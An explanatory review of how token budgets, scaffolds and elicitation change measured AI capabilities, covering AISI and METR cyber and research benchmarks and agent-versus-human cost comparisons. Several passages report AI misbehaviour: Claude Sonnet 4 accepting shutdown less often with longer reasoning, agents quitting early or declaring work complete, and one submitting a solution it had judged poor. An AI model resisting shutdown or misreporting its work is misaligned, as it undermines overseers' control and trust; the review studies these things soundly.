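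### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also reused their runs to compare one long attempt with several shorter ones. They split a fixed total budget between the attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded within its share.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, same total | Ten runs ahead from a total of |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
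| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Splitting the budget across several attempts helps only when each share is large enough to finish the task. Answering a medical question takes a few thousand tokens, so ten attempts fit within a fairly small budget. An agent repairing software has to read the code, try a change and run the tests, and a tenth of a modest budget is too little for all three steps.

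The benefit of splitting the compute budget into short runs was also smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator who relies on many short attempts may therefore underestimate the newest models most.

The single run of 5 million tokens and the ten runs of 500,000 had the same total limit, but the number of tokens they actually used could differ a great deal. Most single runs ended early because the model was repeating itself, which left tokens unused, while ten separate runs gave the model ten chances to start somewhere new. On Humanity's Last Exam, the comparison is therefore largely between a stuck run and a set of fresh starts. The result still gives a practical reason to restart a stuck model, but it doesn't show that 5 million tokens of continuous work are less effective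 than ten runs of 500,000.

The two largest gains also come from the benchmarks where a user would find it hardest to pick the right answer out of ten, and where another AI model marked the answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models re-mark a sample and found that GPT-4o-mini, the original marker, had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. Errors at that rate could inflate the result for ten attempts by about half a point at most.

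On HealthBench, where scores normally run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's scores differed from the stronger models' scores with a standard deviation of about 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that this matters little because the errors were too low as often as too high. Such errors would cancel out in an average, but the test is whether at least one of ten answers passes a mark of 0.38. If errors of that size were independent, an answer that deserved 0.20 would pass about 23% of the time, and ten such answers would produce at least one pass 92% of the time. The errors clustered by question, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so the gain of 28 points on HealthBench is probably too high.

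### More tokens for hacking tasks

The first cybersecurity evidence came from a smaller study that AISI and Irregular published in March 2026. Each organization tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular 1,000 turns. In earlier tests, extra budget had rarely changed the results, because models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a failure.

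Both organisations found that the success rate kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models gained more. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

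The 8% of AISI's tasks that were first solved with between 10 million and 50 million tokens would be only five or six tasks in a suite of 71, so the exact percentage isn't very reliable. AISI acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and that it couldn't fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. But Irregular saw the same pattern on different tasks with its own software, so the pattern is less likely to be an artifact of AISI's set-up.

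### Horizons and doubling times at different budgets

The budget has an even larger effect on task-length horizons. The leading models' horizons rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours on short cyber tasks, and AISI reports that another recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

For models from the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the horizon's doubling time as 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million. At the midpoints of those ranges, 79 and 45 days, a horizon would grow by a factor of 2.2 and 4, respectively, over 90 days.

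These figures aren't directly comparable with AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 143 days. That estimate also used 2.5 million tokens, but it covered late 2024 to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. The drop from 143 days to between 67 and 91 comes from measuring newer models over a shorter period, and only the further drop to between 40 and 50 days comes from the change in token budget.

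The 14-hour estimate is fragile because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite, which AISI described in May as 12 hours. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and AISI had few human completion times for them. AISI also said in May that it couldn't calculate horizons without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, yet two months later it published one for 50 million tokens.

The later method fits a logistic curve with a penalty, which can produce an estimate even when the models almost never fail. The estimate then depends partly on the penalty and on how the curve extrapolates to tasks longer than any in the suite. Unless AISI had since added longer tasks, 14 hours is beyond the range of its data. The 60% figure depends on the same estimates for the newest models, so it may also be very inaccurate.

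The direction of the effect is a much safer conclusion, since cumulative scores can't fall as the budget grows. A separate study by Lyptus Research found the same direction on other hacking tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon, from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

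### The Last Ones

AISI gave its largest budgets to The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The agent starts inside the network without a password and must find weaknesses, steal credentials and move through about 20 machines to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that an expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks.

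AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full results in April 2026. With up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 runs according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's May figures.

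Ten runs aren't enough to rank these models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The average number of steps uses more of the information in each run. For several models, though, AISI made 10 or 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only 5 beyond, so a bend in the curve near that point may reflect the change in which runs are averaged.

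Reports also differ on whether the best model had reached a plateau. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used the newer version and found that its curve had flattened at a high level, though short of the full 32 steps. Both findings can be right, because a model that usually completes most of the steps has few left to gain. In the same data, Sonnet 4.5 also flattened, but at a low level, presumably because it had reached a step it couldn't manage. A plateau alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has nearly finished the task or is stuck at an early step.

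The Last Ones simulation also favors long runs because it has no defenders watching the network and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. On a well-defended network, every extra hour of probing gives defenders another chance to notice, so an attacker might not get to use 100 million tokens even if they could pay for them.

### When longer reasoning lowers the score

More thinking can also make an answer worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, they tell the model that someone has an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant sentences about probability, and then ask how many fruits there are, to which the correct answer is always two.

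Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning and 85% to 90% right when it reasoned at length. Irrelevant code lowered its accuracy to about 80%. The distractions affected OpenAI's o3 less, and its accuracy on the version with code improved when prompts asked for more reasoning. But it had trouble with trivial questions worded like famous puzzles. One mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models tended to recognise the puzzle and apply its complicated solution.

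In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but when Opus 4 reasoned more, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they asked for more or less reasoning and set a token allowance. In the second, they let the model decide how long to reason, took five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. Accuracy fell most with longer reasoning in the second set-up, where DeepSeek R1, for instance, dropped from 70% to 30% on the counting questions with the most distractions.

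That comparison doesn't establish that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is already having trouble with a problem. On a set of logic puzzles, models worked through the clues in order in their shortest answers, but kept testing possibilities and questioning earlier deductions in their longest ones. When the experimenters controlled the reasoning length, accuracy on those puzzles rose for some models and fell for others. The smaller drop for Opus 4 on the counting task is better evidence of cause and effect, since it appeared when the experimenters asked for longer reasoning.

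Gema and colleagues' results do not conflict with AISI's. Gema and colleagues searched for tasks where reasoning hurts performance, and found no such effect on standard arithmetic benchmarks. They also lengthened the reasoning before a single answer, up to about 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues held the reasoning at each step to 16,000 tokens, the level at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks, and spent the larger budget on more steps and more submissions. An agent can use extra tokens to run a program and see it fail, which gives it new information, while a model counting fruit can only reread the same sentences.

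*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably help with tasks that depend on factual knowledge and sometimes lowered accuracy.

A model's answers about itself can also change with the length of its reasoning. In a multiple-choice test about being switched off, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 as reasoning grew longer, and rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%. Most other safety tests showed no clear trend for any model. The questions were hypothetical, and Sonnet 4's longer answers often included doubts about whether the preference was real. Still, a safety test that used only short reasoning would have missed the change.

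In at least one case, training reversed the effect. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio language models whose accuracy collapsed or fluctuated as they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for needless reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

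## Agents and people compared at equal time or cost

A capability curve that keeps rising shows that a larger budget helps the agent, but finding out whether a person would have got further with the same budget requires a second curve, for people. Few studies have measured one. In the two best-known comparisons, both of which used agents that are now well out of date, agents did better than people when time was short and worse when it was long.

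### RE-Bench

RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) is the set of seven machine learning research problems in METR's original suite. One problem is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. Another is to run an experiment on scaling laws, the rules that relate a model's size and training to its performance. Human experts worked on the same problems for about eight hours at a time. The best agents of 2024 scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had more time.

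The agents' long budgets were made up of shorter attempts. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which follows RE-Bench's method, a 32-hour budget means 16 attempts of two hours each. The testers ran 24 attempts at each task, repeatedly drew 16 of them at random, and kept the best score in each draw. For the scaling-law task they used the average instead, because the agent can't see its score there and so couldn't pick its best attempt.

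When an agent's time budget is spent on separate attempts and only the best is kept, its score rises more slowly as the budget grows. Suppose that scores on two-hour attempts are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The best of four attempts (8 hours) averages 0.71, and the best of 16 (32 hours) averages 0.85. The first quadrupling of the budget adds about 0.21, and the second adds about 0.15. Each attempt starts from scratch, whereas a person who works for eight hours builds on their earlier work throughout.

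The method's result also depends heavily on the luckiest run. If draws allow repeats, as they usually do in a bootstrap, the best of the 24 attempts appears in about half of the samples of 16. The comparison matches total working time, but the 16 attempts can run in parallel, so 32 hours of agent work may take only two hours. A team with a deadline might therefore prefer the agent even where the person scores higher.

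### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal on longer tasks. An agent has to reproduce the results of a recent machine learning paper without seeing the original code. A rubric written with one of that paper's authors splits the work into many small requirements, and an AI model grades each one.

The human curve comes from eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people attempted each of four papers. After a week, only the person with the best result on each paper continued, working part-time for up to four weeks in all. OpenAI's o1 worked on the same papers for 36 hours.

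o1 led at first, but its score hardly improved after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and were ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers with longer human attempts, people reached 41.4% after 48 hours and o1 reached 26.6%. Across all 20 papers in the benchmark, tripling o1's time limit from 12 to 36 hours raised its score from 24.4% to 26.0%.

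Some details of the comparison favour people. Their score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over three runs, and they could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. But Starace and colleagues counted the hours when a participant's computer ran experiments unattended, which makes people look slower than they were.

The early lead is much larger when measured in money. A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400, or $33 an hour if the cost was spread evenly. At $150 an hour, the 24 hours a person needed to overtake o1 would cost up to $3,600. So in its first hour, o1 got most of the way to its final score for perhaps a hundredth of what a person would charge for the same result. Spending the other $3,567 on o1 would have improved its score only a little.

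### Newer agents and longer runs

Newer models score much higher on RE-Bench. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average of 1.27 for that model and 1.04 for its predecessor. A score of 1 matches a human-written reference solution. On the fine-tuning script, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the reference solution. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 also passed four of the tasks on nearly every attempt.

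The 2024 reversal is now poor evidence about where people would overtake an agent, but these results don't establish that agents beat people at every budget. The reference is one fixed solution, which people with 32 hours might also beat. The scores come from the model's developer, and the tests of Gemini 3 Pro left out the two tasks that need internet access.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. It also ran the models at shorter limits, starting from 1/128 of the full time. Each doubling of the limit added about 5 points to the scores of the two GPT models. For the two Claude models, the gain per doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. None of these four models levelled off early as o1 had. But the scores aren't scaled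 to human performance, so they can't show whether people would gain more from the extra hours.

RE-Bench's way of combining attempts may also suit newer agents less well. Some of the 2024 agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour ones. Cole and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either one full-length run or two half-length runs on five of their tasks, and kept the half-length run that scored higher on the practice cases. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher than the one they kept, and would still have scored 3.4 points higher if they had always kept the better half-length run. A 32-hour score built from two-hour attempts could therefore underestimate what these models would do with 32 hours of continuous work.

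Cole and colleagues also showed how much a stated time limit can change an agent's score. When they told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four to design the aircraft, its score rose by 14.3 points, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. GLM-5.3 worked for the same time and got the same score with a stated limit of eight hours as with sixteen. PaperBench took o1's early scores from a run with a 36-hour limit, so o1 might have scored differently with a one-hour limit.

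Agents given the same budget as people may also leave much of it unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research agents that finished with over half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had recommended rejecting the paper. A person might have used the remaining hours to improve the paper.

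Comparing agents and people at equal cost is hardly practical when the agent is very cheap. In a pilot of *Buildrix* (2026), a building engineering benchmark, agents averaged 78 points on eight tasks and engineers averaged 84. The average agent run cost between $0.20 and $1.22, depending on the task. At $150 an hour, $1.22 pays for about 30 seconds of an engineer's time. It would be more useful to know whether spending more on the agent would close the six-point gap, but a single score per task doesn't show this.

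### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR's July 2026 study measured spending by both agents and people on a problem that people had already worked on for two years. The problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers set 82 successive records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

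METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each further 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then gave six models one run each, starting from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 graphics processors for its experiments and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. The software prompted the agents to continue because they often declared themselves finished without trying very hard.

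Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made the largest real improvements, about 1.5% and 1% respectively. Their expenditure horizons, the spending levels up to which they did at least as well as a person, were $3,300 and $2,300. For the full $10,000, a person would have gained about 4% at METR's rate. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero.

Training times vary slightly from run to run, and an agent that keeps its best result so far also keeps its luckiest measurement. If an agent tried 650 variants, about as many as GPT-5.5 produced, and none was really faster than the original, measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.3% would make the best one appear about 0.9% faster. METR ran every solution that had appeared to make progress at least 40 more times, which removed all of the apparent gains made by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 and some of those made by the other models.

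Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of that money. Cheaper experiments would make the agents better value but barely change the horizons, because a longer horizon requires better ideas. A person charges about $3,750 for a 1.5% improvement, so a person would have caught up with Opus 4.8 at that price even if its 1.5% improvement had cost nothing.

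Part of the improvement was also unlikely to be useful elsewhere. The speedrun's maintainer judged that roughly 70% of the ideas could go into the project, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only that share would limit the horizon to about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5. The rejected changes included freezing part of the model when it was very close to the target, which was too closely fitted to this test. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" but liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data.

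The study measured agents working alone, so it shows little about how much they help researchers who use them as tools. It also doesn't cover the newest models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5), as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes.

### Why agents lead early and then fall behind

METR's apple-picking model accounts for this pattern. Suppose a tree has 1,000 apples and an agent can reach only ten of them, which it picks for $1 each. A person can reach them all but costs $5 an apple. With a budget of $10, the agent picks ten apples and the person picks two. The person catches up at $50 and leads at larger budgets.

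Earlier work by people doesn't necessarily shorten the agent's horizon in this model. If people have picked half of the apples from all over the tree, only about five remain within the agent's reach. The remaining apples are also harder for a person to find, though, and if each now costs a person $10, the person still catches up at $50. But if a similar agent has already picked the ten low apples, the next agent gets none. METR started its agents from a record that already included at least one AI-generated improvement, so their horizons may be shorter than they would have been from a purely human record.

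Another explanation is that agents lose track of what to do next in long runs. PaperBench suggests this for o1, which wrote a lot of code at the start and then failed to plan how to improve it. Having a fresh run take over the finished work could distinguish the two explanations. A fresh start should help if the agent has lost track, but not if the remaining improvements are beyond its ability.

Cole and colleagues ran something close to this test on two tasks, designing concrete buildings and laying out pages. A full-length run gained about 9 points in its second quarter and 2 in its last. Spending one more hour on a new run then added half a point (interval −1 to +2). This result fits the apple-picking model better, though an hour may be too short for a new run to find a different approach.

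The model's assumption that the agent has a fixed reach may also be too strict. METR describes the agents' NanoGPT curves as typically L-shaped, with fast early gains and then almost none. But it also found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving at a roughly constant rate per doubling of spending, well into the thousands of dollars. Plotted against dollars, a curve like that flattens but never quite stops rising. One run per model, ending at $10,000, is not enough to tell such a curve from one that reaches a hard limit.

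### How uncertain the human cost is

The estimates of human time in the NanoGPT comparison are based mostly on recollections. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who remembered spending about 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or 14.5 hours per 1%. An AI judge, Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion for every record and estimated 10 hours per 1%. Because the judge's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' own, METR multiplied the judge's estimates by 1.58 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.62), which gave 16 hours per 1%. The second estimate therefore isn't an independent check on the first.

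The hours of work behind individual records vary widely. One contributor spent 5 hours on a 1.3% improvement, while another improvement of only 0.3% took 16 hours, nearly 14 times as much work per 1%. The judge's time estimates for single records were also unreliable. It estimated about 7 hours for a record that had taken 40, most of them spent on reading and experiments that left little trace in the code.

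The estimate also leaves out work that is hard to assign to any one record. One contributor reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That adds 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that contributors reported in interviews, on average, for work on the record itself. The estimate also excludes the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the improvements. It omits the contributors' computing costs too, but these would add little, at $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all of their records. One contributor said that the bottleneck was ideas, whereas the agents spent most of their money on experiments.

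These omissions matter because the horizons are so sensitive to the human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold increase in the assumed cost of human labor makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long and GPT-5.5's 59 times as long. METR considers the ranking roughly stable, but GPT-5.5 leads at the lowest cost. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 limit on each agent's spending, so it relies on extrapolating the curve. The improvements of about 1% and 1.5% are much more reliable because they don't depend on what people cost.

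### Whether longer tasks cost agents more

Both NanoGPT and PaperBench compare spending on a fixed problem. A related question is how an agent's costs grow as the tasks get longer. AISI looked for the cheapest success on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly a power law:

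$$T_{\min}(h)=c\,h^{a},\qquad a\approx 0.7\text{ to }1.0$$

Here *h* is the human time, *T* is the fewest tokens that any agent needed and *c* is a constant. If the exponent is 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, so tokens per human hour stay the same. If the exponent is 0.7, the longer task needs only five times as many tokens, so tokens per human hour fall by half.

AISI illustrates the rule with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Token use rises much faster in these examples than the exponent implies. Even at an exponent of 1, if an hour-long task needs 1 million tokens, a 40-hour week needs 40 million. The examples may describe ordinary runs rather than runs that use the fewest tokens possible. AISI had not yet published the full analysis when it gave these figures.

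The method probably makes long tasks look cheaper than they are. The data include a task only if some agent solved it within the token limit, so long tasks that need more tokens are missing. Errors in the human times also tend to flatten the fitted line. Counting only the cheapest successful run leaves out the cost of failed runs. If a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens, but the success rate falls from 80% to 40%, the average cost per success rises by a factor of 10 to 20.

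### Larger tasks or less efficient spending

The total cost of running agents has risen steeply since reasoning models appeared. This may be because agents are doing longer tasks, or because they cost more relative to a person doing the same task. Plotting cost as a fraction of human cost, as Redwood Research recommends, would separate these explanations, which have different implications for how long progress can last. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all later use, but every task adds a new inference cost. If progress depends on spending an ever larger fraction of the human cost, it stops being useful once agents cost more than people.

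Suppose an agent costs 5% as much as a person. If each doubling of its task-length horizon takes twice the compute, the agent still costs 5% as much after any number of doublings, because the human cost also doubles each time. Redwood Research expects agents to follow this pattern at first and then get worse returns. It suggests that a doubling might then take eight times the compute in areas where answers are easy to check. Over three doublings, the agent's cost would rise from 5% of the human cost to 20%, then 80%, then 320%.

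Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from better models that extended the efficient part of this curve, completing longer tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost. It thinks some results, such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably relied instead on much more compute relative to human cost. Its charts use invented data.

Ord is less optimistic, suggesting that agents' costs may be rising faster than their horizons. If an agent's cost triples each time its horizon doubles, while the human cost only doubles, an agent that starts at 10% of the human cost will be more expensive than a person after six doublings. The agent could then complete long tasks, but people might not want to pay for it to do so.

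A reader of Redwood's post suggests checking whether inference costs double faster than horizons do. But the measured cost depends on the token limit that testers set. If they raise it for every new model and the agents use the extra tokens, costs will rise even when most of those tokens contribute nothing. A better test would find the least that each model must spend to reach most of its horizon, including the cost of failed attempts and experiments, and divide this by the human cost of tasks that long. If Ord is right, this fraction will rise with each generation of models, whereas if Redwood is right, it will stay about the same and newer models will have longer horizons even when limited to, say, 5% of the human cost.

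Nobody has published that comparison for a long series of models, but some results are relevant. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on the cyber tasks every model could solve, the newest model needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest, which supports Redwood's view. AISI's exponent also fits Redwood's efficient range, although it was measured across tasks of different lengths rather than across successive models.

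In the OWE-Bench results, higher scores sometimes came with much higher spending and sometimes did not. Every model attempts the same tasks, so the human cost is fixed, and a model that spends more per attempt spends a larger fraction of that cost. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% at $105 per attempt, while Fable 5.1 had scored 29.1% at $88, so higher spending can account for only a small part of that gain. But Gemini 4 Carbon cost four times as much as Gemini 4 Argon ($196 against $49) and scored about 9 points higher (32.8% against 24.1%).

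Ord's concern looks most justified on problems such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where people have already found the easy improvements. Opus 4.8's result cost up to $10,000, and a person would have produced it for about $3,750 if METR's estimate of the human cost is right.

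## Experiments that vary elicitation effort

In all of these experiments, a better prompt or scaffold might have raised the agents' scores without any extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for every model, so their curves are a lower bound on what the same models could do with a set-up tuned to each benchmark.

An agent uses tokens on every task, but a prompt or tool can be reused in every later run once someone has written it. The cost of elicitation per run therefore depends on the number of runs. If an engineer spends $20,000 worth of time improving a scaffold, that adds 83 cents to each run in an experiment of 24,000 runs, or $200 to each run in an experiment of 100. More elicitation effort can also raise token use, because a scaffold that has the model propose eight actions at every step needs more tokens than one that has it propose a single action. To measure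 what the extra effort achieved, testers should keep the token budget the same or report the cost with the score.

### What testers can change

Changing the prompt takes the least effort. Testers can clarify the task, add solved examples or supply a few missing facts, such as the date or how the tools work. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) gives the example of an agent that submits an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. Telling the agent how many remain and reminding it to check may fix this. A better prompt can't help much if the model doesn't understand the subject.

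Tools let the model attempt more kinds of tasks. The scaffold controls what the model sees at each step, how it keeps track of a long task and whether other copies of the model plan or check its work. Retrying a task, or selecting among several answers, helps only when there is a reliable way to check the answers.

Fine-tuning means training the model further, usually on a fairly small set of examples. Because it changes the model itself, it can remove refusals or teach the model to use a tool properly. But it can fail for ordinary reasons, according to *When does capability elicitation bound risk*. A model may do better with strategies that no person would use than by imitating human demonstrations, and it may need more examples than the testers have.

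### Early estimates of the gains

Papers that introduce these techniques test them on different benchmarks, which makes the gains hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need compute *C′* to reach that score, then

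$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

One of their examples is a model that checks solutions to mathematics problems. Lightman and colleagues had trained it on human judgments of every step, which raised the score by 8 percentage points compared with training it on final answers alone. On the same test, using about 200 times as much training compute had raised the score by 20 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the gain is

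$$200^{8/20}\approx 8$$

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically cost less than 1% of the original training, but some techniques made the model far more expensive to run:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | unchanged |
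| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, lower elsewhere | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold that searches through possible solutions (LATS) | over 10 | about 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | 200 times |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and the inventors of a technique may have chosen tests that suit it. A large gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that test. The table gives a gain of over 10 for LATS, but applying the straight-line method to its published scores gives about 400. The same method gives 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. They also expected diminishing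 returns from combining techniques, so two techniques with gains of 10 each would probably give less than 100 together.

The estimates also come from models that had little of this training. Developers now train reasoning models to think step by step, for example, so adding that instruction to a prompt should produce a much smaller gain today.

In March 2024, METR (2024) published an experiment that separated the effect of the developer's work from that of the testers'. METR ran agents based on GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. A simple agent succeeded 5% of the time with the raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and 30% of the time with OpenAI's version from June 2023. That increase was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

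METR then spent considerable effort improving the agent. It rewrote the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically more capable once a developer has trained the model well for this kind of work.

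Both steps are uncertain. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% is probably too low, which would overstate OpenAI's contribution. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which allowed a limited form of training, so full access to the weights might have raised the 38%. Still, an evaluator who tests an early version of a model could miss most of what the finished version can do.

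Extra scaffolding can lower a model's score. METR tried two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent running the same model.

### Where the scaffold made little difference

A common objection to METR's horizon estimates is that its scaffolds are too simple. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked extensively on their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which should presumably get more out of their models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether they do, using the newer task suite.

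METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, runs the model in a basic loop of taking an action and seeing the result. In its other scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the best-rated action. Claude Code and Codex are closer to ReAct, but they have much longer prompts and tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Claude Code can also start extra copies of the model to search through code or plan.

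With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of METR's bootstrap samples. With GPT-5, Codex gave a longer time horizon than Triframe in 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR's earlier trials with other models had not shown major improvements.

The set-up may have slightly favoured METR's scaffolds, because METR compared each product with the scaffold that seemed to suit its model better in preliminary runs (ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5). METR also used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version trained for Codex, though it doubted that GPT-5-Codex would have more than doubled the horizon. A shortage of tokens was probably not the problem, since raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

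OpenAI and Anthropic designed Codex and Claude Code for programmers who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan, assessed its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. These habits may have cancelled out the benefits of better tools.

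### Where the scaffold changed the result

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. On 3 September 2026, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, OpenAI's new model got two very different scores on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the costs as well:

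| Scaffold | What the model keeps between requests | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard scaffold at maximum effort. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast. A likely reason is that Astra could reuse its earlier reasoning in the adapter, whereas in the standard scaffold it had to work things out again from its notes.

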